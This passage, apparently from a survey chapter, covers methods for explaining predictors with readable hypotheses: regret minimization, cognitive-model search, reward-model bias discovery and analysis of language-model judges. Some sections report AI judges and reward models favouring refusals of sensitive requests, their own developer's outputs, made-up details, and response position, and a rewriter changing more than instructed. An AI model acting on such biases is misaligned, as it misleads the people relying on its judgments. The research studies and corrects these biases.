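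Current models would probably fail less often than these percentages suggest, because the tests used models that are now several years old and the quality of the descriptions depends on the model writing them. When Puri and colleagues replaced a very small Llama model with GPT-4o, the purity of the descriptions rose from 0.35 to 0.73. GPT-4o-mini already reached 0.70, however, so better models may bring smaller gains from here.

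A correct sentence can also produce poor marks. In the test with five Wikipedia topics, HypotheSAEs described one topic as hurricanes or tropical storms, which GPT-4o judged equivalent in meaning to the true topic, Atlantic tropical cyclones. But the marks for this sentence matched the true topic with an F1 score of only 0.52, perhaps because storms in other oceans fit it too. The score for episodes of *The Simpsons* was 0.92. Unusually, this test has an exactly known ceiling, since perfect marks for all five topics would give an AUC of 1. HypotheSAEs reached 0.84, which is 68 percent of the possible improvement over guessing.

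Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, show that a language model can miss a pattern even when its data contain enough information to find it. They gave GPT-4o examples of the inputs and outputs of hidden programs, formal languages and equations. Its answers stopped improving after about ten examples, while Bayesian algorithms, which weigh many candidate rules against the data, kept improving on the same examples. The algorithms had the advantage of searching a set of rules designed for each problem, but their progress shows that the later examples contained information GPT-4o didn't use. This fits the finding that 50 texts gave no better descriptions of autoencoder units than 20.

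Geng and colleagues examined 20 of GPT-4o's failures for each type of problem. For programs, 17 came from overcomplicated hypotheses, while for equations, 16 came from overlooking information in the examples. GPT-4o did better when it could choose its own inputs and see the results. It improved less when it was given the same inputs and results without having chosen them, so part of the benefit came from testing its own ideas.

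In HypotheSAEs, GPT-4o writes each description from a fixed set of texts and cannot test it on new ones. But calculating a unit's value for a new headline takes almost no compute. To test whether a unit responds to surprise, a language model could write two nearly identical headlines, only one of which contains a surprise, and revise the description if the unit's value hardly changes.

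## Using what the hypotheses miss to write better ones

When a list of hypotheses recovers only part of the predictor's advantage, researchers can look at the cases where the rest of that advantage arises. They can then use those cases to write new hypotheses:

1. Fit the readable model and compare its prediction with the predictor's for every case.
2. Collect the cases where the two predictions differ most.
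3. Look for something these cases have in common, and add it as a new hypothesis or use it to revise an old one.
4. Refit the readable model and repeat.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) calls this *scientific regret minimization*. "Regret" refers to avoidable errors, which are errors on cases that the predictor shows can be predicted.

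In an example from economics that Liang describes, Fudenberg and Liang looked at games where a machine learning algorithm predicted people's moves correctly but the simple theory that people choose the best response to random moves did not. Players in those games behaved as if they disliked risk. Adding risk aversion made the theory match the algorithm, and it continued to predict well in new data from other games.

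### Why the predictor is a better guide than the outcome

Looking for the largest gaps between the readable model and the actual outcomes works badly for headlines. If no hypothesis distinguishes the two headlines in a pair, the readable model gives each a 50 percent chance, so its error is 0.5 whichever headline won, and all such pairs look equally worth reading. But the predictor might give headline A an 85 percent chance in one of these pairs and a 52 percent chance in another, which suggests that the first pair contains something the hypotheses miss.

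For numerical outcomes, Agrawal and colleagues compare the two approaches mathematically. Let f be the true average outcome for a case, g the readable model's prediction and f̂ the predictor's. The observed outcome is y = f + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². Researchers want to find cases where f − g is large, but they don't know f. They can use y or f̂ in its place:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

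E[(f̂ − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(f̂ − f)] + E[(f̂ − f)²]

Measuring what the hypotheses miss against the observed outcome y adds the noise in that outcome. Measuring it against the predictor's output f̂ adds the predictor's own error, and a term that depends on whether that error is related to the error of the hypothesis-based model. More training data reduces the predictor's error but doesn't make a single outcome less noisy, so with enough data the predictor becomes the better guide to what the hypotheses miss.

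Suppose the readable model g has a mean squared error of 9 against the true function f, the predictor has one of 4, and the two models' errors are uncorrelated and average zero. If the noise variance is 25, the true error f − g has a correlation of 0.51 with the gap between the readable model and the outcome, and 0.83 with the gap between the readable model and the predictor. If the noise variance is 1, the first correlation rises to 0.95 and the second stays at 0.83, so the gap to the outcome is the better guide. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough data once their predictor outperformed the readable model. This is only a rough rule, because the predictor in this example outperforms the readable model at both noise levels, but the gap to the predictor is the better guide only when the noise variance is 25.

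Noise is especially harmful here because researchers read only the cases with the largest gaps, and the largest random errors get larger as the number of cases grows. Noise matters much less when researchers compare the average errors of two complete models. In the first equation, it adds the same σ² to every readable model's error, so on enough cases the model with the lower average error is also closer to f.

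Using the predictor also misses some cases. If it makes the same mistake as the readable model, there is no gap between them, so the case never appears on the list.

### Moral decisions about driverless cars

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decide whom a driverless car should kill when it can't save everyone. They used 15.2 million decisions about an empty car and two groups of pedestrians. Their initial readable model assigns a value to each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog. It subtracts one penalty from a group that is crossing illegally and another if the car must swerve to save the group. This model has 22 parameters. The predictor is a neural network with over 3,000 parameters and 42 inputs that describe the same dilemmas.

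The largest gap between the readable model and the data came from a dilemma in which 99.4 percent of 649 people let the car kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. The readable model predicted 11.5 percent and the network 16.8 percent. The 99.4 percent is almost certainly wrong, because only 11.3 to 25.5 percent of people chose to kill the humans in 44 similar dilemmas. Sampling error for 649 people is only about 1.5 percentage points, which suggests a fault in the data. A researcher guided by the raw data would have first tried to explain why people preferred the pets.

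The largest gaps between the readable model and the network made more sense. They came from dilemmas in which the car would hit a human crossing illegally unless it swerved into an animal crossing legally. In one of them, the readable model predicted that 69.9 percent of people would let the human die. The network predicted 27.2 percent, and the actual figure was 30.1 percent. In the readable model, the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues therefore added a separate preference for saving humans over animals.

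Other large gaps suggested a preference for the young over the old. Both preferences matched contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the experiment, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as doctors against other people, and then combinations of features. They tested every version on dilemmas left out of the training data. The last column below is calculated from their AUCs, with guessing as the baseline.

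| Model | AUC | Recovered share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values for characters only | 0.779 | 84% |
| With the two penalties | 0.814 | 94% |
| Round 1, six contrasts | 0.823 | 97% |
| Round 2, finer contrasts | 0.825 | 98% |
| Round 3, combinations of two features | 0.829 | 99% |
| Round 4, combinations of three features | 0.830 | 99% |
| Neural network | 0.833 | 100% |

The four rounds closed most of the gap to the network, but the gap was small because the initial model already recovered 94 percent. More than half of the improvement came in the first round. The network also seems to have learned the six contrasts by itself, since adding them to its inputs helped when there was little training data but made almost no difference when there was a lot.

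Agrawal and colleagues then ran preregistered experiments with new participants to check three patterns they had found. In one, participants were 11 to 28 percent less likely to save a criminal over a dog than to save another human over a dog. Another tested whether people are more lenient towards children who cross illegally when no adult is with them, and three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant.

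### Choices between gambles

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) used a similar comparison to improve on prospect theory in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*. They collected people's choices between two gambles in 9,831 problems and tested each model on about 1,000 problems left out of its training data. The accuracy below is the percentage of problems in which a model predicted the gamble most people preferred.

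| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Expected utility theory | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained neural network | 84.81% |

For the first two models, neural networks learned the best curves for how people value money and, in prospect theory, how they distort probabilities. These models' lower accuracy is therefore probably due to the theories themselves, which value each gamble independently of the other, while the unconstrained network can use both gambles at once.

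Peterson and colleagues looked for the problems where this network most outperformed the theories. In some, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. Others set likely losses against high uncertainty. They concluded that people use different strategies for different problems, and built a model that mixes two curves for money and two for probabilities. If one gamble is better in every outcome, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people choose the worse one.

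The mixture closed 73 percent of the gap in accuracy between prospect theory and the unconstrained network. Measured by squared error, it did at least as well as the unconstrained network. But it is only partly readable, because two other neural networks determine how to mix the curves for each problem. Peterson and colleagues found that the choice of money curve depends mainly on the largest and smallest outcomes and on how much the outcomes vary. This finding describes the two networks, but the mixture still depends on them for its accuracy.

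### A language model's strategy and its correction

The networks for moral decisions and gambles needed a lot of data, and the simpler models predicted better on small datasets. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) address this problem with Centaur, a single predictor they made by further training the language model Llama 3.1 on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments.

They used it to study an experiment with fewer than 100 participants, who judged which of two products was better. Each of four experts had approved or disapproved of each product. The participants knew how reliable each expert was, from 90 percent for the best to 60 percent for the worst. Binz and colleagues asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One of its answers was that people choose the product with more approvals and follow the best expert in a tie.

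Binz and colleagues turned this strategy into a formula and scored it with the *Akaike information criterion* (AIC), which combines a model's fit with a penalty for each fitted parameter, so lower scores are better. The strategy scored 181.7, better than the three strategies from the original study but much worse than Centaur's 72.5. They then inspected the ten choices with the largest gaps between the two models. In all ten, the participant had chosen the product with fewer approvals, but one of those approvals came from a better expert.

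The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend, in which the experts, from best to worst, have the weights

w = σ(1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − σ)(1, 1, 1, 1)

A product's value is the sum of the weights of the experts who approve of it. σ is fitted separately to each participant. If σ is 0.8, the weights are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. A product that only the best expert approves of has a value of 1, and one that only the two worst experts approve of has a value of 0.7. The strict rule would favor the second product because it has more approvals. The blend scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

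Binz and colleagues conclude that people combine two rules of thumb, whereas the original study found that they weight the experts by reliability. The choices alone can't settle this, because a blend of the two rules also weights the experts. It differs from the original study's version mainly by letting the weights vary from person to person. The researchers also fitted σ to the same choices that they used to calculate the AIC, so the score doesn't test the model on held-out data. Centaur's training data included other participants from this experiment, so the study doesn't show how well Centaur would work for a completely new one.

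In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the search for patterns, which they say researchers usually do by staring at the cases until they recognize one. They gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, the code of the current readable model and the choices that Centaur predicted noticeably better than it did, and asked for an improved version. After five rounds, the average AIC over repeated runs was 80.72 (standard deviation 17.05). This is close to Centaur's score, but the results varied so much that a single run could easily have ended with a much worse model. The best model scored 71.73. Several of the models gave extra weight to the best expert, much as the blend does.

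### Programs that predict how people and animals learn

A language model can also search for readable models without a list of the current model's failures. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, studied a task in which people or animals learn from rewards which option to choose. A language model wrote short programs to predict the next choice and repeatedly modified the ones that predicted well. For each of three species, the programs outperformed the best existing models. The search scores whole programs on the actual choices, so noise in individual choices matters less than when looking for patterns in single cases.

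Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* that earlier searches of this kind had not matched neural networks. Their method, DataDIVER, came much closer on five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. They measured accuracy by the typical probability that a program gave to the choice a subject made, and tested the programs on subjects left out of the search.

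On the human data, the most accurate programs beat the best handcrafted model by 5.8 percentage points but fell 0.9 points short of the neural network. They therefore recovered about 87 percent of the network's improvement over the handcrafted model. On three of the four animal datasets, the programs outperformed the networks by 0.14 to 1.0 points.

These programs were long and repetitive, and a standard measure of code difficulty estimated that they took 12.7 times as much effort to understand as the handcrafted models. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore had a language model simplify them while keeping their accuracy above a set minimum. Programs simplified under the lowest minimum were easier to understand than the handcrafted models, but the researchers often could not fully understand those simplified under the highest. Simplifying reduced accuracy, so no easily readable program was as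 accurate as the best unreadable ones. Still, 54 of the 58 programs predicted significantly better than the handcrafted models.

Some of the programs also led to new findings that are easy to state. In the human task, people repeatedly pressed one of four keys and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The programs suggested that people remember only the latest reward for the key they just pressed, while their estimates for the other keys drift towards the recent average. If so, a high reward on the last turn should make people more likely to press the same key again, but high rewards on earlier turns should make them more likely to switch. In standard learning models, earlier rewards also encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues found the pattern the programs had predicted in the data.

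### New hypotheses within chosen groups

A new hypothesis about text may predict the outcome only because it repeats something researchers already know. In the mug shot study, Ludwig and Mullainathan avoided this by matching defendants on grooming before looking for a second feature. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026) do something similar for text in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*. The researcher chooses a covariate, such as topic or year, and the method looks for hypotheses that hold among texts with the same value of that covariate.

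They note that speeches about national parks can seem typical of one party only because some states have more public land. Suppose Republicans give 70 percent of 1,000 speeches from western states and 40 percent of 1,000 speeches from elsewhere. Each party mentions parks in 20 percent of its western speeches and 2 percent of its others. Republicans then give 67 percent of the speeches that mention parks and 53 percent of the rest, although both parties mention parks equally often within each region.

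Xu and colleagues build on HypotheSAEs and change only how the lasso selects units. Their first method subtracts each group's average from the unit values and the outcomes before running the lasso, which would remove the difference in the parks example. It also gives more weight to texts from small groups, so that large groups don't dominate the selection.

This works only if a property's effect has the same direction in every group. If questions attracted readers to science stories and put them off other stories, the two effects could cancel out. The second method therefore adds products of the unit values and the covariate to the regression, so the lasso can select a unit that matters in only one group.

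Xu and colleagues tested both methods on artificial comparisons with known answers. The F1 scores below measure how well the marks for the generated hypotheses matched those for the correct ones. In the reference condition, the language model received examples sorted by the correct answer.

| Artificial comparison | Ordinary lasso | Subtracting group averages | Adding products | Reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
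| Relevant groups are rare | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Effects reverse between groups | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.79 |

Each method helped only with the problem it was designed for, so researchers need some idea of which problem they have. Including the covariates in a language model's prompt didn't help reliably.

The evidence from real data is weaker. Experts on politics and education rated hypotheses about congressional speeches and mathematics lessons for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Hypotheses found only by subtracting group averages scored 3.10, compared with 2.50 for those found only by the ordinary lasso. Each average covers just five hypotheses, and each subject had two experts.

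Xu and colleagues don't report what share of a predictor's accuracy the new hypotheses recover. Conditioning could lower that share. Mentions of parks help predict a speaker's party, so removing that hypothesis may reduce accuracy while making the list more useful to someone who studies political disagreement. To raise the share, researchers could instead use their existing hypotheses as the covariates and add whatever the method finds to the list.

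### Where the loop works and where it stalls

The readable models that came close to their predictors all had few inputs. A moral dilemma takes 42 numbers to describe, and a choice between two products takes eight expert ratings. *Discovering Cognitive Strategies with Tiny Recurrent Neural Networks* reports that networks with one to four units often match larger ones on reward-learning tasks, which suggests that a few quantities are enough to predict choices in those tasks.

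Most of these studies also started from good theories. Prospect theory was already within 2.5 percentage points of the unconstrained network, so researchers only had to find a few exceptions. Research on headlines has neither advantage. Two headlines can differ in topic, tone, wording and much else, so someone who reads the ten pairs with the largest gaps could probably find several things the pairs share by chance.

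As the readable model improves, its gap to the predictor also becomes a worse guide. When g gets close to f, the difference f̂ − g is mostly the predictor's error. Further rounds would fit the readable model to the predictor's mistakes, which would not improve its predictions of the outcome. The remaining exceptions are also harder to put into words, as the three-feature combinations in the moral model show.

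Sometimes a researcher should reject a pattern even though it improves accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues cite medical image models that relied on information specific to one hospital. They prefer to have people choose new features, partly because people can recognize and exclude such patterns. Automating this step removes that check, and *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) warns that searches led by language models inherit biases from the models' training data. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds checks beyond predictive accuracy, such as whether the data can determine a model's parameters and whether they relate to independent measures of people's traits.

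Liang points out that if the readable model is already close to the best possible accuracy for its inputs, new formulas won't help and researchers have to measure something else, such as the images shown with Upworthy's headlines.

Researchers can also create new cases when the existing ones reveal no more errors. Liang describes how Fudenberg and Liang trained an algorithm to predict where their simple theory of games would fail, then used the algorithm to design new games and had people play them. The theory did predict play in these games poorly, but people's moves followed consistent patterns that another model explained better.

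## Predicting the outcome versus describing what the model uses

Readable hypotheses can predict an outcome well without describing the predictor, and they can describe the predictor well without predicting the outcome. With R² as the scale and the average outcome as the baseline, the two measures are

recovered share = R²(hypotheses, outcome) ÷ R²(predictor's output, outcome)

fidelity = R²(hypotheses, predictor's output)

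where R²(a, b) is the fraction of the variation in b that a regression on a accounts for.

The two numbers are equal if the hypotheses are related to the outcome only through the predictor's output. To see why, let g be the best fit of the hypotheses to the predictor's output f̂, and let b be the weight of f̂ in a regression that predicts the outcome y. If the hypotheses are uncorrelated with what this regression leaves unexplained, their best fit to the outcome is b × g, apart from a constant. Then

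recovered share = [b²Var(g)/Var(y)] ÷ [b²Var(f̂)/Var(y)] = Var(g)/Var(f̂) = fidelity

A gap between recovered share and fidelity therefore means the hypotheses are related to what the predictor gets wrong. In the mug shot study, the full list of readable variables had a recovered share of 66 percent and a fidelity of 27 percent.

### High on one measure and low on the other

Suppose a headline predictor's output is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance. One part is a real signal about clicks. The other gives higher scores to headlines that contain numbers, because of a coincidence in the training data that doesn't hold for new readers. The hypothesis "contains a number" then has a fidelity of 50 percent, because it accurately describes the second part, but a recovered share of zero, because that part doesn't help predict new readers' clicks.

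The opposite happens when a hypothesis describes a feature the predictor never learned. If puns attract clicks but the predictor can't detect them, "contains a pun" has a positive recovered share and a fidelity of zero. The heavy-faced ratings were partly like this, since they helped predict judges' decisions even when combined with the network's output. Enough hypotheses of this kind could raise the recovered share above 100 percent without explaining any of the predictor's behavior.

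To tell these cases apart, researchers can regress the outcome on both the predictor's output and the hypothesis. "Contains a pun" would get a positive weight, because the output lacks that signal. "Contains a number" would get a negative weight, to offset the excess weight the predictor gives it. A property that the predictor already weighs correctly would get a weight near zero.

### Two properties with a correlation of 0.9

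A hypothesis can also score high on both measures and still be wrong about the predictor. Suppose a reward model, trained to predict people's choices between chatbot responses, scores a response only on how much relevant detail it gives. Detailed responses tend to be long, so assume the correlation between detail and length is 0.9. Length then accounts for 0.9², or 81 percent, of the variation in the scores. If length is related to people's choices only through detail, its recovered share is also 81 percent. But making a response longer without adding detail would not change its score.

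A regression of the scores on both properties would give length a weight of 0, but only if someone has thought to add detail to the list. It also needs about five times as many responses as it would if the properties were uncorrelated, because only 19 percent of the variation in length is independent of detail. The measurements must also be accurate. If noise makes up a fifth of the variation in an annotator's ratings of detail, the regression gives length a standardized weight of 0.51 and the ratings 0.48, so length looks slightly more important than detail even though the model doesn't use it.

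Another option is to look at responses that are above average in length but below average in detail, or the reverse. If both properties follow a normal distribution, these make up about 14 percent of responses. The score follows detail, so a prediction based on length gets the direction wrong for all of them.

### Changing one property alone

Researchers can also create the cases they need by editing a response. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, distinguish two quantities for a property W and a reward R:

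observed difference = E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

causal effect = E[R(Y₁) − R(Y₀)]

The observed difference compares responses that have the property with other responses that lack it. The causal effect compares two versions of the same response, Y₁ and Y₀, that differ only in that property. In the example above, length has a large observed difference and a causal effect of zero.

Language models can rewrite a text to change one feature, but they tend to change other things too. Reber and colleagues tested this with film reviews, adding typos only to those that began with a vowel. The first letter should not affect the reward. One review with typos received a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also corrected the typos, although its instructions were to change nothing else, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel, and the reward stayed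 at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that it has no effect.

RATE therefore always compares a rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite. This gives the right answer on average if the side effects are the same in both directions and simply add to the reward. In the vowel test, the estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added.

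In real reward models, the observed differences for length were much larger than the effects that RATE estimated. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artifact of naive comparisons. The result still depends on how the response is lengthened. If a model rewards only detail, an instruction to add information would raise its score, but an instruction to pad the text would not.

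Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used rewriting to test hypotheses that a language model had proposed about Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model. A property counted as a bias if adding it raised the reward but Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stand-in for human judgment, preferred the version without it. Of the 17 candidates, 10 met this standard on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers to questions about political opinions.

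None of the sampled responses contained triple spaces, so the property explains none of the variation in their scores. Its fidelity on that sample is zero, even though triple spaces affect the reward model's scores. This is the reverse of the length example, where the property had high fidelity but no effect.

However, passing the test doesn't show that a property is described correctly. One confirmed bias was towards quotations attributed to named officials in answers about events that never happened. Wang and colleagues also found a strong preference for made-up details in general, so the preference for quotations may be a special case of a broader bias.

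The size of an effect also depends on the prompts and on the rewriter, the language model that edits the responses. Formatting an answer as a list raised the reward by 2.30 on requests for how-to guides, but by only 0.02 on a broad mix of prompts. When two rewriters added the same property to the same response, the resulting changes in reward correlated at only about 0.5. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over many responses and used three rewriters.

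### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers who explain predictions from numerical inputs have long disagreed about whether an input the model doesn't use should get any credit if it correlates with one the model does use. Much of the argument concerns *Shapley values*, which come from game theory and divide a prediction among its inputs. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected prediction when that input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

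The expected prediction depends on what one assumes about the hidden inputs. The *observational* version infers them from the known inputs. The *interventional* version treats them as independent of the known inputs, as if someone had set the known ones by hand.

The reward model from the earlier example gives a score of 1 to a response that is one standard deviation above average in both length and detail. In the observational version, learning the length first raises the expected score to 0.9, and learning the detail adds the remaining 0.1. If the detail comes first, detail gets the full 1 and length gets 0. Averaging the two orders gives 0.45 for length and 0.55 for detail. The interventional version gives 0 for length and 1 for detail.

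*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the opposing positions. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the observational one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, objecting that the interventional one tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, such as a ten-word response full of detail.

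Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice between interventional and observational explanations depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change, so the explanation should be true to the bank's model. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict loan defaults and ranked each applicant's inputs using both kinds of explanation. They then reset up to ten inputs to the average, in the order of each ranking. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more, because the observational ranking gave high ranks to some inputs that the model hardly used.

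A biologist who wants to know which genes affect the response to a drug has little interest in any particular model, so the explanation should be true to the data. Chen and colleagues tested this case with real gene measurements from leukemia patients and a drug response simulated from 40 of 1,000 genes. When they fitted a lasso, the observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also credited correlated genes that the lasso had dropped. With a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the interventional ranking did about as well, and fitting took seconds instead of six hours.

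The lasso in HypotheSAEs can drop units in the same way, including ones that matter to readers, so someone who wants to understand clicks should also look at the dropped units.

Credit for an unused input can also help in an audit. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The observational version gave some credit to body mass index, which the model did not use, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use. A bank could use the same method to check whether its model depends indirectly on a characteristic the bank deliberately left out. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that some researchers welcome this ability to show indirect influence, while others consider it a paradox.

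Recovered share describes the data rather than the model, because any hypothesis that predicts the outcome raises it. Fidelity is a correlation with the predictor's output, so properties the model doesn't use can raise it too. Finding out what a model responds to requires changing its inputs and observing how its output changes.

### Concept discovery for language-model judges

Companies and researchers increasingly use language models as judges that choose the better of two responses. When the hypotheses are about a judge's verdicts, each verdict is both the outcome to predict and the output of the model to be explained, so predicting the outcome and matching the model are the same task.

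Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, collected verdicts from three judges on 27,734 pairs of responses. To find 32 units that describe how two responses differ, they compared several techniques, including sparse autoencoders and *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. The supervised methods in the table applied these techniques to a layer of a network trained to predict the verdicts.

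| Method | Units with a reliable name | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | AUC, Gemini 3 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger autoencoder and lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised sparse autoencoder | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The most readable method, the ordinary sparse autoencoder, recovers 35 to 47 percent of the best supervised method's improvement over guessing. That figure includes the 14 units without a reliable name. Wedgwood and colleagues attribute the gap to nonlinear relationships between the embeddings and the verdicts. Part of it may simply be because the supervised network also received the prompt, while the other methods used only the difference between the responses.

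The judges' preferences differ from people's on some of the named units. All three judges tended to prefer responses that focus on concrete structures and measurable processes, while people tended to prefer flexibility and openness to uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favored refusals of sensitive requests more than people did. These results come from regressions that control for length, but an unmeasured property that often accompanies concreteness could still explain them.

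GPT-5.1's apparent favoritism toward OpenAI's models is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-5.1 chose those models' responses 12 percentage points more often than people did. But in about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.1 preferred the OpenAI response and people did not, the unit for fulfilling harmful requests instead of refusing them was active for that response. Wedgwood and colleagues think this probably explains some of the difference.

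The evidence on position is stronger because the researchers randomized the order of the responses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response 61.2 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Position must have caused this difference, and no hypothesis about a response's content could describe it.

*Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) extracts readable rules from judges that flag harmful prompts, and reports separately how often the rules agree with the judge and how much performance they lose. For one judge, IBM's Granite Guardian, the rules agreed with 74 percent of its verdicts on a dataset called XSTest and lost no performance. If performance here means accuracy against the correct labels, the rules were as accurate as the judge even though they decided 26 percent of the cases differently,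 and each was right in half of those cases.

Other studies of judges start from a suspected bias and edit the input. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) changes one irrelevant property of a response, such as its length, while preserving its quality. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attaches labels such as "expert" or "human" to responses and checks whether the judge mentions the label when explaining a changed verdict. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) combines such edits with changes to a bias-linked direction in the judge's internal representation.

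### Testing explanations and named features by intervention

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. Predicting the decision the explanation was written for is much easier, because many plausible stories can fit a known decision, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns.

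He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, measured both how well explanations predict a reward model's choice and how well they describe what it uses. Language models read two responses and explained why the reward model had preferred one. Another model then added the named property to the losing response and removed it from the winning one. If the explanation is right, the losing response's score should rise and the winning response's score should fall. The researchers also trained explainers on the results of these edits. The table shows success rates for one reward model, FsfairX, on 300 new pairs with three explanations each. Contrastive Explanations is an older method that chooses from a fixed list of properties.

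| Explainer | Predicts the preference | Adding works | Removing works | Both work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contrastive Explanations | 74.5% | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on GPT-4o's explanations | 73.6% | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| The same model, also trained on interventions | 91.6% | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

The first two methods predict preferences equally well, but GPT-4o's explanations pass both interventions much more often. Even the best explainer fails at least one intervention about half the time. The rewriter may have caused some of these failures, because the test uses single rewrites, which Reber and colleagues found unreliable.

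The explanations still helped repair the reward model. He and colleagues added suspicious properties, such as padding and overconfident wording, to losing responses and trained FsfairX to keep rejecting them. Its accuracy on a test of such tricks rose from 70.2 to 77.8 percent, compared with 74.8 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data.

Researchers can also intervene on the named units inside a network. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) did this in GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". A sparse autoencoder produced units that responded strongly when a particular name was the right answer and weakly when it was the wrong one. Removing one such unit weakened the model's preference for that name, but the model still gave the correct answer 98 percent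 of the time after 15 of them were removed at once. The model seems to have other ways to reach the answer, so a unit can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it.

The most selective units were not the most influential. Among ten units, selectivity and the effect of removal had a correlation of −0.56. With so few units this could be chance, but it doesn't support the common practice of ranking units by selectivity. When Munigety reworded the sentences, the units responded almost as strongly as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 to 0.42 on the model's internal scale. We may therefore learn much less from a unit's name about what the unit does on new text, even if the name still matches its activity there.

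## How the recovered share grows with the number and length of hypotheses

Twenty hypotheses usually recover more of a predictor's advantage than five, so a recovered share is hard to judge without knowing how many hypotheses were used. The *trade-off curve* gives, for each number K, the largest share that any list of K hypotheses can recover. The horizontal axis can instead show *description length*, the number of bits or words needed to state the hypotheses and the rule for combining them. Nobody can try every possible list, so a measured curve shows only what one method found, and a better method might recover more with the same number of hypotheses.

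### Signal in a few features or in thousands

Suppose the predictor's signal is a sum of independent features, and each hypothesis describes one of them perfectly. Their contributions to R² then add up, and the best list of K hypotheses describes the K most important features. The shape of the curve depends only on how quickly importance falls from one feature to the next. If the kth feature contributes in proportion to 1/k², ten hypotheses recover

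(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/100) ÷ (π²/6) = 1.550 ÷ 1.645 = 94 percent

where π²/6 is the total for infinitely many features. If importance falls as 1/k instead, and there are 10,000 features, ten hypotheses recover

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10,000) = 2.93 ÷ 9.79 = 30 percent

| Hypotheses | Importance falls as 1/k² | Importance falls as 1/k, 10,000 features | 10,000 equally important features |
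| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 61% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 94% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 99% | 53% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 76% | 10% |

Recovering 90 percent of the signal takes six hypotheses if the kth hypothesis contributes in proportion to 1/k², but more than 3,700 if it contributes in proportion to 1/k. Each doubling of the list roughly halves the unrecovered share in the first case and adds only about seven percentage points to the recovered share in the second.

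These percentages are measured by R². The recovered share rises faster with the first few hypotheses when measured by AUC. If the signal is weak, ten hypotheses that recover 30 percent by R² would seem to recover about 55 percent by AUC.

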